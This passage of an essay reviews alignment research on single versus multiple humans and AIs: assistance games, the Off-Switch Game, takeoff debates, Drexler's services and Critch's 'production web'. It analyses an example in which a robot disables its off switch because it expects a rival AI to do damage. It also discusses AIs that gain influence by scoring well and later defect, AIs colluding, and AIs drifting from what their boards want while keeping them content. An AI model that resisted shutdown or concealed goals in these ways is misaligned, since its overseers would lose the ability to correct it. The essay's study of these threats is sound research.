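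Their remedy is to learn from behaviour that has consequences for the person demonstrating. If Ana actually has to spend those 18 minutes in the kitchen, exaggerating has a downside for her. They calculated the effect for three people who vote on three options, where the most popular option wins and chance breaks ties. A voter whose favourite would only tie can do better by voting for her second choice, if she values it enough. Voters with a third of all possible preferences therefore sometimes have a reason to lie. If each voter also personally receives the option she votes for, and this matters as much to her as the group's result, the share falls to a ninth.

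The remedy weakens as AIs become more capable, because the more of the work an AI does, the less people lose by misrepresenting their wishes while they teach it. In the original office-supplies game, the human makes 2 items and the robot makes 90, so her own output is a small part of what she gets.

A robot that serves several people also needs to know more about each of them. Suppose Ana values option A at 0.51 and C at 0.49, while Ben values B at 0.51 and C at 0.49. Each demonstrates their favourite, so the robot sees only A and B. Option C would give them 0.98 in total, almost twice the 0.51 they would get from A or B. In the July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues proved that a robot that learns from such choices and then commits to one option can lose reward in every later round. With one perfectly rational human, the same approach loses nothing once the robot has learned. They proposed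 that the robot should refuse to carry out a choice a person has already made, which pushes people to reveal their second and third preferences.

### Principals with different beliefs

A year after CIRL appeared, Critch and Russell (2017) had already studied a robot with several principals. Their paper, *Servant of Many Masters*, proved the theorem behind Ana and Ben's bet on the weather and illustrated it with a robot that will divide a cake between two people. Each values half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Ana is 90% sure that it will be red, and Ben is 90% sure that it will be green.

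A split gives each of them 20, while a bet on the colour for the whole cake gives each an expected 0.9 × 30 = 27. Each therefore prefers the bet, even though half a cake is worth more than half as much as a whole one. No robot that gives Ana's and Ben's interests fixed weights can carry out the bet. If it favours one of them strongly enough, it will hand that person the whole cake whatever the colour, and otherwise it will split the cake.

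Critch and Russell's proof uses a trick that resembles the coordinator in CIRL. In an imaginary problem, a weighted coin decides whether the robot is in the world as Ana sees it, where only her reward counts, or the world as Ben sees it, where only his does. The robot does not know how the coin landed. If the coin is fair and the robot sees a red cake, the probability that it is in Ana's world rises to 90%. Giving her the cake is then worth 27, splitting it 20, and giving it to Ben 3. For a robot's plan to be one that no other plan can improve on for one person without being worse for the other, the robot has to act as it would to maximize reward in this imaginary problem.

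The two principals have become one imaginary principal, so the problem again has a single decision-maker. But this works only after Ana and Ben have agreed on the starting weights and each has learned the other's beliefs. It also assumes that the robot knows what they want, so it leaves out the incentive to lie. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), which presents an earlier version of the result, lists these among the problems still to solve and suggests CIRL as a starting point for learning what each principal wants.

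Critch's introduction is some of the clearest evidence of how the forecast of a dominant AI affected research. He started from Bostrom's argument that the first AI systems with superhuman abilities may play a pivotal part in directing civilization, and asked whose values they would serve. He imagined two nations that might share an extremely powerful AI, and feared that they would race to build separate ones if they could not agree on how a shared one should behave. The theorem was meant to make sharing more attractive. An expectation much like the one in the common account led Critch to study an AI with more than one principal, as it had led Yudkowsky to include all of humanity in 2004.

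Critch and Russell considered the one-human problem important and unsolved. In their joint paper, they called it "already a very difficult one" and wrote that CIRL had only begun to address it. They defined the principal in this problem as one human or a team in close agreement. *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making* (Desai, Critch and Russell, 2018) presented the result on differing beliefs to a wider machine-learning audience.

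### The off switch

The four researchers who introduced CIRL also used it in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) to study whether a robot would let a human switch it off. A robot that maximizes a fixed reward has a reason to disable its off switch, since it cannot finish its task once it is off. Earlier work on corrigibility had at best made an agent indifferent to its switch. The paper shows that a robot uncertain about the human's wishes can have a positive reason to keep its switch working.

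The robot is considering an action that is worth *U* to the human. Only the human knows *U*. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Switching the robot off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it is worth −20.

- Acting immediately is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4.
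- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because a rational human will stop the action if it is harmful.

The general argument has the same form. Waiting gives the human the larger of *U* and 0 in every case. On average, that is at least as good as always getting *U* and at least as good as always getting 0. The robot's incentive to wait is therefore

E[max(*U*, 0)] − max(E[*U*], 0)

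where E stands for the average over the robot's beliefs. This is never negative. It is positive whenever the robot thinks that the action might be good and might also be bad. If the robot is certain which it is, the incentive is zero.

The incentive also depends on the human's judgement. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wrote that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, waiting in the numerical example is worth 8 − 12*e*, so the robot should wait only if the human errs less than a third of the time. If the robot is 99% sure that the action is worth 10, it should override anyone who errs more than about 2% of the time. Designers cannot fix this just by making the robot very uncertain, because a robot that has little idea what people want is not much use to them.

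Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described the game as a stand-in for situations with many humans and many machines, and left the effect of a second human to future work. The result depends on the person at the switch wanting what the robot is trying to achieve, so it can fail with two people. Suppose the robot serves both Ana and Ben, and Ana controls the switch. An action that lowers her payoff by 1 and raises Ben's by 10 benefits the pair overall, but she will stop it if she considers only her own payoff. A robot that maximizes the sum of their payoffs would therefore rather bypass her.

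Giving "off" a value of 0 assumes that no other AI matters. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues do this "without loss of generality", which is correct if being off has a fixed value that both players know, since that value can be subtracted from every outcome. But suppose that if the robot is switched off, another company's AI will take over the work and do damage worth −50. If the human knows this, she will let the robot proceed even when its action is worth −20, and the robot still has no reason to bypass her. If she doesn't know it, she will switch the robot off when its action is worth −20 and end up with −50. Waiting for her decision is then worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, while acting immediately is still worth 4, so a robot that knows about the rival will disable its off switch to get her the better expected outcome.

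If the value of 0 for shutdown means that little happens after the robot stops, it assumes that no rival takes over. If a rival might take over, the result also requires that the human can predict what the rival will do about as well as the robot can. This is hard to satisfy, and a robot that is wrong about a rival would behave the same way as one that is right. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also gives shutdown a value of 0.

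A forecast of one dominant AI would justify ignoring rivals, since none would be left to take over. Assuming an ordinary household robot with no competitor in the house would also justify it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues suggested a third reading, in which the two players stand for "the human race and the sum total of all AI systems". A value of 0 then makes sense because no AI is outside the game. But on that reading the switch turns off every AI, so the game no longer describes the choice a company faces when its own system misbehaves.

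### Assistance games in 2025 and 2026

Three recent papers still study assistance games with one human and one assistant, although Fickinger and colleagues published a version with several principals in 2020. The largest experiment of the three is in *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025), where an AI that can't see the plan helps a person build a house in an environment based on the video game Minecraft. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible plans, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals.

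The method trains one neural network to predict both the plan and the person's next actions, and then searches for helpful moves. In tests with a simulated human, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and cut the number of actions the human took from about 245 to 179. Real participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate an expert and 4.0 for a human expert. When the assistant built walls too high and a participant broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the rest.

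Laidlaw and colleagues hope to train chatbots in a similar way. A simulated user would have a task hidden from the chatbot, and the two would take turns writing messages until the user ended the conversation. Because the chatbot's reward would depend on the task rather than the user's approval, it would have a reason to ask what the user meant and less reason to make bad work look good. They mainly argue that this would improve on how companies train assistants now, but they add, citing Russell, that assistance games could become central to controlling a superintelligent AI. Their focus on improving assistants fits the explanation that commercial products keep the one-human, one-AI framing in use. Their interest in superintelligence shows that the older concern about control has survived too, though that concern does not require a single AI.

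The one-human game also remains difficult. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies a human and an assistant who meet repeatedly and learn to work together. It proves that no efficient algorithm can guarantee more than a fraction 1 − 1/*e* (about 63%) of the best possible long-run result, unless a widely doubted statement in complexity theory is true. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) notes that exact planning is still too slow for a robot to do while it is helping someone, and solves the special case in which one step is enough to settle the robot's uncertainty. Such results give researchers a reason to keep working on one human and one robot, however many AIs they expect there to be. Russell co-authored both *AssistanceZero* and the 2020 papers on several principals, so at least one person who continued with the smaller problem knew the larger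 one well.

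## 2015–2019: researchers who expected many AIs and kept the one-to-one definition

Paul Christiano co-wrote both the FairBot paper and *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, and he later led OpenAI's work on aligning language models. He doubted that one AI would overtake the rest of the world. If researchers studied one AI and one human because they expected a dominant AI, Christiano had much less reason than Yudkowsky to study that case.

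### A takeoff that lasts years

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) predicted that world output would double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% in recent decades. The most powerful AIs would therefore arrive in a world that weaker AIs had already transformed.

Christiano called this a slow takeoff, but it is moderate in the terms used here because it would last years rather than decades. The researcher Tom Davidson later modelled such a takeoff. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AIs that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AIs that can do all of them.

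*A slow takeoff might still look fast* estimates how quickly AI can improve and still pass Christiano's test. It assumes that AIs and people can replace each other perfectly, people produce 1 unit a year, and AI output triples every year. When AIs also produce 1 unit, the total is 2, and a year later it is 4, which is the first one-year doubling. Four years before that doubling began, AIs produced only 1/81 of a unit, so the total had risen from 1.01 to 2, and a little human growth is enough to complete a four-year doubling. If AI output grows much faster than this, the one-year doubling comes first.

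Christiano mainly argued that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build and usually almost as useful. Anyone who expects a sudden jump has to explain why a slightly worse AI would not exist or would not matter. For example, if an AI can improve itself, an earlier one could probably do so more slowly. He considered nuclear weapons the biggest exception to this pattern.

He thought the best argument on the other side was the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, since a few million years of evolution produced an enormous difference in power. His answer, quoted at length in Ngo's *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, was that evolution had not been selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so small changes could bring large gains in those abilities. AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful all along, so they should find such gains early. This answer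 is weaker if developers train a system for one purpose and it acquires other abilities as a by-product, as a model trained to predict text may do.

Christiano did not rule out a fast takeoff. In *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the writer Scott Alexander put Christiano's estimate at about one in three. A later comment, apparently by Christiano, raised it to 40–50% by the doubling test. He may have kept working on a single AI as insurance against a fast takeoff, but his requirements for a solution make most sense if there are many competing AIs.

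### One assistant among many

*Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, which came out six weeks after *Takeoff speeds*, does not mention takeoff or explain why its definition has one AI and one operator. Christiano wanted a narrow definition because a broader one would include problems, such as correcting an AI's moral errors, that he thought were much less urgent and probably needed completely different techniques. He also admitted that "what H wants" was hard to make precise. A second operator would make it harder, though he did not give that as a reason for having only one.

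In a postscript, Christiano explained that he had first called his subject the "control problem", following Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. The control problem is how to cope with an AI whose preferences may differ from its operator's, and alignment is the approach of preventing that difference. Christiano therefore took part of his problem from a book whose forecast of a dominant AI he doubted. He also did not always define alignment in terms of a single operator. *AI alignment topics*, his list of topics for research funding, defined it as building systems that "robustly advance human interests".

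In a debate on the Effective Altruism Forum in about 2017, a critic argued that researchers had neglected futures in which no single agent controls society, and recommended more work on game theory and the design of institutions. A commenter whose views closely match Christiano's replied with a more direct defence of studying one AI at a time. The commenter said that a single superintelligence was unlikely, but that this made little difference to the importance of alignment, because people want their AI to do what they want whether or not it can take over the world. The commenter added that when researchers test an idea, they should imagine the AI in a world full of other AIs, built by people with different interests.

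The critic answered that if no AI can quickly win a decisive advantage, developers can build many and discard the bad ones. That would make alignment easier, as long as they can tell which ones are bad. The critic also pointed out that groups with good intentions can still fight because each fears the others, and aligning every AI with its own user would not prevent this.

### Safety at almost no extra cost

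Christiano's expectation of competition did change what he counted as a solution. In a February 2017 essay, he wanted alignment methods to be secure, scalable and competitive. A secure method works even in the least convenient circumstances, and a scalable one keeps working as machine learning becomes more powerful. A competitive one produces an AI as efficient and capable as the best anybody could build without it.

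More precisely, he wanted the share of resources that goes into alignment to fall towards zero as AIs become more powerful. If the cost of alignment were the square root of a project's budget, a project with a budget of 100 would spend 10 on alignment, or 10%, while one with a budget of a million would spend 1,000, or 0.1%.

Christiano's main reason was that nobody can safely adopt an expensive method alone. Suppose a careless company doubles its capacity every year and a careful one grows by 90%. After ten years, the careful company has only 60% of its rival's capacity. Governments could require everyone to be careful, but a country that held back its AI industry might fall behind one that did not. Christiano thought society would accept some cost but would find it harder to agree as the cost rose.

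His second reason, which does not depend on how many AIs there will be, was that a strict standard protects researchers from wishful thinking. They can often see that a method might be competitive, but if it is not, they can hardly tell how far behind it will fall.

The requirement would matter much less if one project were far ahead. A project with a one-year lead could spend six months making its AI safe and still finish first. If it then used the AI to stop its rivals, as in Yudkowsky's pivotal act, it would never have to compete with them again. In Christiano's scenario the rivals remain, so careful projects have to keep up with them indefinitely.

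That is one reason he was dissatisfied with limiting AIs to tasks that people can check. He thought the limit would last only as long as everyone agreed to handicap their systems. Developers would therefore need a way to train AIs to do work that people cannot judge. For example, people can train an AI to write city plans that sound good to them, but they might have to spend billions carrying out a plan to find out whether it is better than any human planner's.

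Christiano hoped to solve this by *amplification*, in which a person with AI assistants makes better judgements than the person could alone. Developers train a new AI on those judgements, use copies of it as the next assistants, and repeat. Both the problem and the proposed solution concern training one system, but the need to keep up with rivals made them more pressing.

In a 2019 interview, Christiano said that competitive pressure is, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. He argued that if everyone's property were perfectly secure, people worried about AI could keep what they had and stay out of the race.

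Even an aligned and efficient AI protects its user only if the user can compete by the same means as everyone else. *The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) states this condition as the assumption that, for any strategy an unaligned AI could use to influence the distant future, a group of humans with similar resources has an equivalent strategy that gains them about as much influence. If people with aligned AIs control 99% of the world's resources and an unaligned AI controls 1%, the people could divide into 99 groups, each as rich as the unaligned AI, and copy whatever it does. They could then expect to keep about 99% of the influence.

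The name comes from an argument about games such as noughts and crosses, in which an extra move never hurts. If the second player had a winning strategy, the first could make any opening move and then follow that strategy too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so the second player has no winning strategy.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected in the comments that people with aligned AIs might be unable to copy an unaligned AI's strategy, because an AI that respects its user's present wishes also respects the user's mistakes, which an unaligned AI can exploit. Christiano replied that he had in mind broader wishes than "start a car company", more like "make me money, and make sure I stay in control of it". But he conceded that people might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time, and he thought this probably belonged on his list of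 ways the assumption could fail.

### Catastrophes without a dominant AI

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) rejected what he called the stereotype of an AI catastrophe, in which a malicious AI surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. He described two other ways people could lose control.

In the first, AIs become very good at reaching goals that people can measure. A campaign can test which messages persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but it cannot learn by trial and error how to help Bob work out whether he should. The police might use AI to reduce reported crime by discouraging complaints. People would notice some of these failures and choose better measures, until the world became too complicated for them to follow. A country that slowed down would fall behind the others economically and militarily.

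The second begins with training, in which developers search through a huge number of possible behaviours and keep those that score well. An AI that wants influence will also score well, because good performance is how it gets more responsibility. Many such AIs could behave well for years. Then a war or a cyberattack might set off so many failures at once that people could not recover, and the AIs would no longer gain anything by cooperating. They would not need to plan this together, since the same crisis would change the incentives for all of them.

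*What failure looks like* describes two catastrophes that both involve many AIs, yet it presents them as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment". Christiano added that with a fast enough takeoff, the basic problems would be much the same but would occur inside one AI laboratory instead of across the world. On that view, the technical problem is the same whether a researcher expects one AI or many.

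Christiano's narrow definition also excluded some problems that many AIs could cause. In the comments, Wei Dai suggested that AI propaganda might drive everyone insane, or that groups of people might settle space with their own AIs and build societies that were terrible in different ways. Christiano considered both problems to be outside intent alignment. Dai found the boundary unclear, because the propaganda seemed to him an extreme case of AIs pursuing what people can measure.

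Carl Shulman, who co-wrote *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined a mixed outcome in the same discussion. The AIs of the United States and China might take over their countries while Japan's stayed under human control, and all three states might survive. In such a world, whether humans or AIs govern a country would depend on how well it had aligned its own AIs, even though no AI would govern everyone.

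### Drexler's many services

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, did change the object of study. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), written at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, he argued that a world could have superintelligent abilities without a superintelligent agent.

His model starts from how people develop AI. They collect data, design systems, train them and test them, and software can gradually take over each of these tasks. AI then speeds up the development of better AI, as in Good's intelligence explosion, but the improvement happens across a whole industry, so no single system has to rewrite itself.

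Drexler called the eventual result *comprehensive AI services*. Each service does a limited task with limited time and resources. If a hospital wanted a new drug, one service might propose molecules, another might predict their side effects and a third might plan the trials, while people chose between the results. Together the services could do any kind of intellectual work, because they could develop a new service whenever somebody needed one. No service would need goals beyond its own task.

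This model led Drexler to different research questions. He wanted researchers to study how to keep services within their tasks and how a development process might accidentally produce an agent with long-term goals. He also proposed training AIs to predict what people would approve of, so that other services could consult those predictions.

Several AIs could check one another's work, and Drexler thought that developers could prevent them from colluding, for example by giving them different training and information and keeping them from building up a shared history. He also argued that a world with sufficiently advanced defensive services could survive even if somebody later built a superintelligent agent with bad goals.

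Drexler's agenda is the best evidence from these years that expecting many systems can lead a researcher to study them. However, it supports the causal claim only for the number of AIs, not the number of humans. In most of his technical proposals, Drexler takes a client's request as given, so he says little about how a service should act when its clients disagree.

One objection to the model is that customers may prefer agents. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the funder Open Philanthropy, raised it in a later exchange with Leopold Aschenbrenner, who was reviewing Carlsmith's report on AI risk. Carlsmith thought that AIs able to make plans and understand their own strategic position would probably be more useful for science, strategy and persuasion than narrower tools. He added that it would be a great comfort if this were false.

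### Whether a gradual takeoff removes the danger

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether the older arguments justified so much concern, though he did not propose a new model of AI. He argued that if AI improves gradually, people are likely to meet milder versions of a problem first and can learn from them.

Garfinkel also objected to treating an AI's goals and abilities as if developers worked on them separately. In the classic story, developers build an extremely capable AI and then discover that they gave it slightly wrong goals. But a cleaning robot that cared only about dust would wreck the furniture from the start, and nobody would consider it a capable cleaner until its makers fixed that. Developers therefore have to make some progress on goals to have a useful product. This argument is weaker against Christiano's second catastrophe,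 in which the AIs perform well until the crisis.

In a 2018 talk, Garfinkel added that a technology can be very important without giving people an early chance to improve its effects. Someone who foresaw the Industrial Revolution might still have been unable to improve how it turned out. His doubts about sudden jumps led him to ask how much effort AI risk deserves, much as Hanson had, rather than whether alignment researchers should study more people or more AIs.

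In August 2019, Daniel Kokotajlo compared AI with the Industrial Revolution to argue that a gradual takeoff could still end with one winner. In Christiano's scenario, though, if capability doubled once a year, a project six months ahead would be only about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. Kokotajlo's conclusion therefore requires progress to become much faster than one doubling a year while the lead stays at about six months.

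Wei Dai described another route to a single winner in his comments on Christiano's essay. AIs might coordinate better than people do, for instance by merging their goals. Companies run by AI would then gain from combining, and a country that wanted an advantage over others might let one AI run its whole economy. In both arguments, years of competition can still end with one dominant AI, so a researcher who rejects a fast takeoff may still expect one. Christiano is still a good test case, because he had doubted the decisive advantage itself since 2014.

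Having many AIs would not necessarily protect people from each other's AIs either. Aschenbrenner (2021), in *Alignment report reviewer questions*, thought it would, because competition already keeps powerful companies and states in check. Carlsmith replied by comparing people to chimpanzees, which have hardly any say in what happens even though no single human rules the world and humans constantly compete. He imagined equally powerful AIs that each try to maximize clicks on a different website. They might hold one another in check while humans lost all influence.

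Aschenbrenner found it implausible that so many different systems would all fail in a similar way. Carlsmith saw an obvious common cause. If nobody had worked out how to align such systems, every developer would be building misaligned ones. If he is right, the one-AI problem matters more as the number of AIs grows, because the same problem remains unsolved in each new system.

A few years after Christiano's essays, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum who had long expected a fast takeoff and a unipolar world asked what to do if neither came true. A former physicist who had moved into alignment research answered that it was a top priority either way, and acknowledged a personal interest in that answer. The reason was again the burden that safety would place on companies, which might all accept 1% more training time but not a hundred times more computing and three extra years of tests.

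The questioner agreed that technical research should continue but had changed priorities within it. Abstract theories of agents now seemed less useful than work on neural networks, and races in which companies cut corners seemed a much larger danger. The former physicist doubted that abstract theory had lost so much value, and suggested that the questioner might be confusing a multipolar takeoff with the separate expectations that AGI will come soon and that it will come from neural networks.

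Christiano's work is strong evidence that the one-human, one-AI framing could survive without the expectation of a dominant AI. He expected competition and built it into his requirements, yet still stated the problem for one AI and one operator. His case cannot show how the framing began, because he took the problem partly from Bostrom. He had also not previously expected a dominant AI, so he is not an example of someone who changed their forecast but kept their research the same.

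## 2020–2026: whether aligning each AI with its own user is enough

Christiano had expected many competing AIs but still defined alignment for one AI and one operator. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger argued that work on this case would leave part of the danger unaddressed. They examined twenty-nine directions for AI research and asked how each could help prevent human extinction. They described the relation between people and AI systems as *delegation*, in which people hand tasks to machines. They sorted the research into four categories, according to whether one or many people delegate to one or many AI systems, from single/single to multi/multi.

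### How one user and one AI become many

Their multiplicity thesis rests on four pathways. Suppose a laboratory has built a powerful AI that reliably does what the laboratory wants.

- Outsiders, such as governments, try to own the AI or share control of it because it could affect them so much.
- The laboratory's founders disagree about how to use it. They may never have discussed the matter, since they weren't sure they would succeed.
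- The laboratory can make money by selling copies.
- Other research groups see what the AI can do and build their own.

Pressure from outsiders and quarrels among the founders add principals. Sales and imitation add AIs as well.

A dominant AI would close only some of these pathways. A laboratory with a decisive strategic advantage could refuse to sell copies and could stop its imitators. But as its AI became more powerful, more outsiders would want a say in it, and the founders would have more to quarrel about. Even a dominant AI would therefore tend to acquire many principals. Critch and Krueger claimed only that the incentives for more people and more systems will probably exist, and did not claim that they would be impossible to resist.

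They explained earlier research's focus on one person and one system by the simplicity of that case and by the concern with extinction. They did not mention a fast takeoff or a singleton. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, so an AI that kills everyone has failed to do what almost any person wants. On this question, researchers can treat billions of principals as one. People who agree on survival may still disagree about how to achieve it. For example, two governments can both want to survive and each refuse to disarm first.

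Russell gave a similar reason for the model he had helped to create. In a 2019 book, he presented the single human and single machine as a model of humanity and its machines, "each construed monolithically". Critch and Russell (2023) quoted this remark in *TASRA* and judged that such a view of AI is not enough. Russell's reason, like the explanation from simplicity, concerns how to draw a model and includes no forecast of which AI will win. But both explanations came years after the framing.

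Critch and Krueger described an optimistic view on which ordinary politics might be able to deal with the effects of many people having many AIs. For example, scientists discovered in 1973 that certain chemicals damage the ozone layer, and 14 years later governments agreed to ban them in the Montreal Protocol. Engineers with no formal hierarchy also agreed on the protocols that run the internet.

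The pessimistic view was that people would fail to coordinate unless researchers had prepared technical solutions in advance. On 6 May 2010, trading programs that belonged to competing firms interacted in a way that crashed the US stock market. Critch and Russell put the fall at over a trillion dollars within minutes, though people later reversed it. In the First World War, generals had machine guns and mustard gas before they had tactics suited to them.

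The ozone layer thinned slowly enough for diplomats to meet, but the trading programs acted faster than people could respond. Critch and Krueger illustrated the effect of speed with a thought experiment in which, ten years from now, half of humanity can think a thousand times faster. To these people, a week of diplomacy would feel like about 19 years. The change might speed up science and peace-making, but it might also speed up pollution or tempt people to seize power. The fast thinkers are people doing exactly what they want, so the example shows what could still go wrong if one-to-one alignment were solved.

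Critch and Krueger declined to predict which view would prove right. They recommended working on the problems of many people and many AIs before society needs the answers, reasoning that pessimistic predictions are most useful when they lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. This is a sensible argument for precaution, but it does not establish that one-to-one alignment would be insufficient.

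### Two aligned AIs and one lake

A small invented example puts numbers on the problem that Ana and Ben met when their assistants bid for the same concert ticket. This time, Ana and Ben each own a fishing boat on the same lake, and each has an AI that runs the boat exactly as its owner would wish. Each AI can restrain its catch or exploit the lake. The owners' payoffs are:

| | Ben's AI restrains | Ben's AI exploits |
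|---|---|---|
| **Ana's AI restrains** | Ana 3, Ben 3 | Ana 1, Ben 4 |
| **Ana's AI exploits** | Ana 4, Ben 1 | Ana 2, Ben 2 |

This is the same kind of game that the FairBot programs play. Whatever Ben's AI does, Ana gets 1 more if her AI exploits, so it does, and Ben's AI exploits for the same reason. Each owner gets 2, although both would have got 3 if neither AI had exploited. Both AIs are aligned with their owners, who would make the same choices themselves, so training the AIs to serve them better would change nothing.

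Ana and Ben could talk to each other, so anyone who fears this outcome has to explain why their very capable AIs would not arrange a deal. The example also leaves open whether such an outcome could be catastrophic, since it ends only in a poor catch.

### The production web

In 2021, Critch published a story in which humanity dies out although no single person or machine causes it. Competing software firms sell an assistant that recommends profitable decisions to managers. Managers find it can do nearly all of their work, and a version for engineers starts to improve the assistant itself. Within a few years, software and robots can do almost any job more cheaply than people. Goods become cheap, most people who lose their jobs get generous payments, and life improves in almost every country. Companies that keep human staff fall behind.

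Automated companies in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing begin to trade mainly with one another, because other automated companies respond fastest. Eventually they can together make everything they need, a closed loop that Critch called the *production web*. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just appeasing them. By the time everyone agrees that something is wrong, people depend on the web for their basic needs and cannot stop it. The companies use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen until nobody can survive. In the 2023 version by Critch and Russell, people might still be able to shut the web down, but doing so would cause decades of economic disruption and possibly famine.

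Critch told several versions of the story. Managers lose their jobs first in one and engineers in another, but every version ends the same way. He called such a process *agent-agnostic*, meaning that the outcome hardly depends on who carries out each step. His example was a group of friends walking to a restaurant. Persuading the whole group to eat somewhere else can be easier than persuading one friend to leave the group. If competition drives the production web in a similar way, correcting one company's AI would just let another company take its place.

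One reader objected that the story assumes companies always adopt the most efficient method. Real companies can stay inefficient for years, and customers or voters may turn against automation. This would slow the process and give people more time to respond, but it would stop the process only if the inefficient companies could survive indefinitely.

### Which decision would an aligned AI get wrong?

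The story started a long argument in the comments. Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher who works on the mathematical theory of alignment, saw the story as an ordinary alignment failure, because the AIs that run the companies do not serve their owners. She did not see why it required a new kind of alignment research. She accepted that having many AIs could raise other problems, since aligned AIs might interact wastefully and might have to compete with unaligned ones. She suspected that making an AI safe always makes it somewhat less capable, in which case aligned AIs would need a large head start.

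Christiano asked Critch to name a decision that a company's aligned AI would get wrong. He argued that an aligned company would also automate everything, trade with other automated companies and produce as efficiently as it could, but would use the proceeds as its shareholders wished. If food and oxygen ran short, its AI would work as hard to secure them as it had worked to build factories. It would explain the danger to the board, since the board would want to know.

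He had found a real gap in the argument. In 2021, Critch wrote that each company roughly aimed to maximize production in its industry, which no shareholder wants for its own sake. Critch and Russell later replaced that aim with a mixture of profitability, size, market share and status, which the AIs had learned by imitating business leaders. Training could plausibly produce such an aim, but a company that pursues market share while its owners run out of air is still not doing what they want.

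Another commenter offered a better candidate for the decision. A company can raise the value of its shares by poisoning the society in which its shareholders live. Suppose that 1,000 companies of equal size have separate groups of owners. Each company can earn its owners 10 by polluting, but its pollution does 1,000 of damage, spread evenly over all the groups. Polluting therefore gains a company's owners 10 and costs them 1, so the company's aligned AI recommends it. If all the companies pollute, each group gains 10 and loses 1,000. This is the same problem as in the lake example, with more participants and a much worse result, and it doesn't require any company to have a strange objective. It leaves open Christiano's other question of why AIs that can foresee the result would not negotiate a way out.

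Critch answered that alignment comes in degrees and that competition reduces it. In his scenario, the AI that runs a company at first checks regularly with the board. This slows the company, so the board tells the AI to act without checking. The AI warns that its decisions will drift from what the board wants, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree, partly because antitrust law restricts deals between competitors.

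Christiano replied that an AI which keeps a board content while drifting further from what the board really wants is a standard example of misalignment. Under his 2018 definition, whether such an AI is aligned depends on what it knows. An AI that is honestly trying to serve the board but makes mistakes because it can't ask questions is still aligned, while one that can see its actions will kill the board members and continues anyway is not. Critch's story works only if the AIs remain ignorant of the danger for a long time, or warn boards that feel unable to act.

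Carl Shulman doubted that everyone would feel unable to act. A few governments control most of the world's wealth and military power, and they already regulate companies for much smaller reasons than extinction. He argued that honest AI advisers would tell these governments that an unregulated race would kill them too, and that there are few enough of them to negotiate. He acknowledged that this could change if AI let small countries or companies match the great powers before anybody stopped them.

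Another participant described a war that could break out despite good intentions. Two governments hand military decisions to AIs that are aligned but bad at bargaining. The AIs sincerely recommend automatic threats as the safest policy, the governments agree, and a crisis triggers the threats before people can intervene. Shulman thought governments were unlikely to give such incompetent systems so much control, and he expected an AI able to fight a nuclear war to be able to forecast one. The example is still a fair warning that an AI can be intent-aligned without being competent.

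### Whether aligned AIs could learn to cooperate

Kosoy suggested that one-to-one alignment might solve the bargaining problem too. People with aligned AIs could ask them to design new AIs that cooperate well. Even an uncooperative AI would have a reason to change itself, as long as there was some chance its rivals would do the same.

The lake example supports her if the AIs can inspect each other, as the FairBot programs do. Suppose Ana's AI commits to restraining its catch only if it can verify that Ben's AI has made the same commitment. If Ben's AI has, Ana gets 3. If it hasn't, her AI exploits and she gets 2, the same as before. She can't lose by committing, so even a tiny chance that Ben's AI will cooperate makes the commitment worthwhile. But if an AI that plans to exploit can pass the inspection 10% of the time, Ana's AI will sometimes restrain alone, and it also gives up its own chance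 to cheat. The commitment is then worthwhile only if the chance that Ben's AI has made it too is above about 11%. The argument therefore depends on being able to inspect the AIs reliably, which people can't yet do with large neural networks.

Christiano also doubted that ruthless companies would gain much by neglecting people. He imagined an economy in which the average owner reinvests 99% of income and one owner reinvests 95%, spending the rest on human needs. He estimated that this owner's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold. If the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the reinvestment rate, the share falls by only about 31%. The owner would still be thousands of times richer than at the start.

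Critch replied that he worried about the early years. He imagined two rival cultures that both care about human life. In one, a business culture that cares only about growth gains influence, and the other culture copies it to keep up. The AIs faithfully serve the people in these business cultures, who have stopped caring whether humanity survives. Christiano asked why people who want only growth would win against people who care about others but still invest most of their money. Critch thought the growth-minded parts of both cultures would cooperate with each other especially well. Christiano saw no reason for this, since a manufacturer that shared its methods with a foreign rival would lose money, and they did not settle the point.

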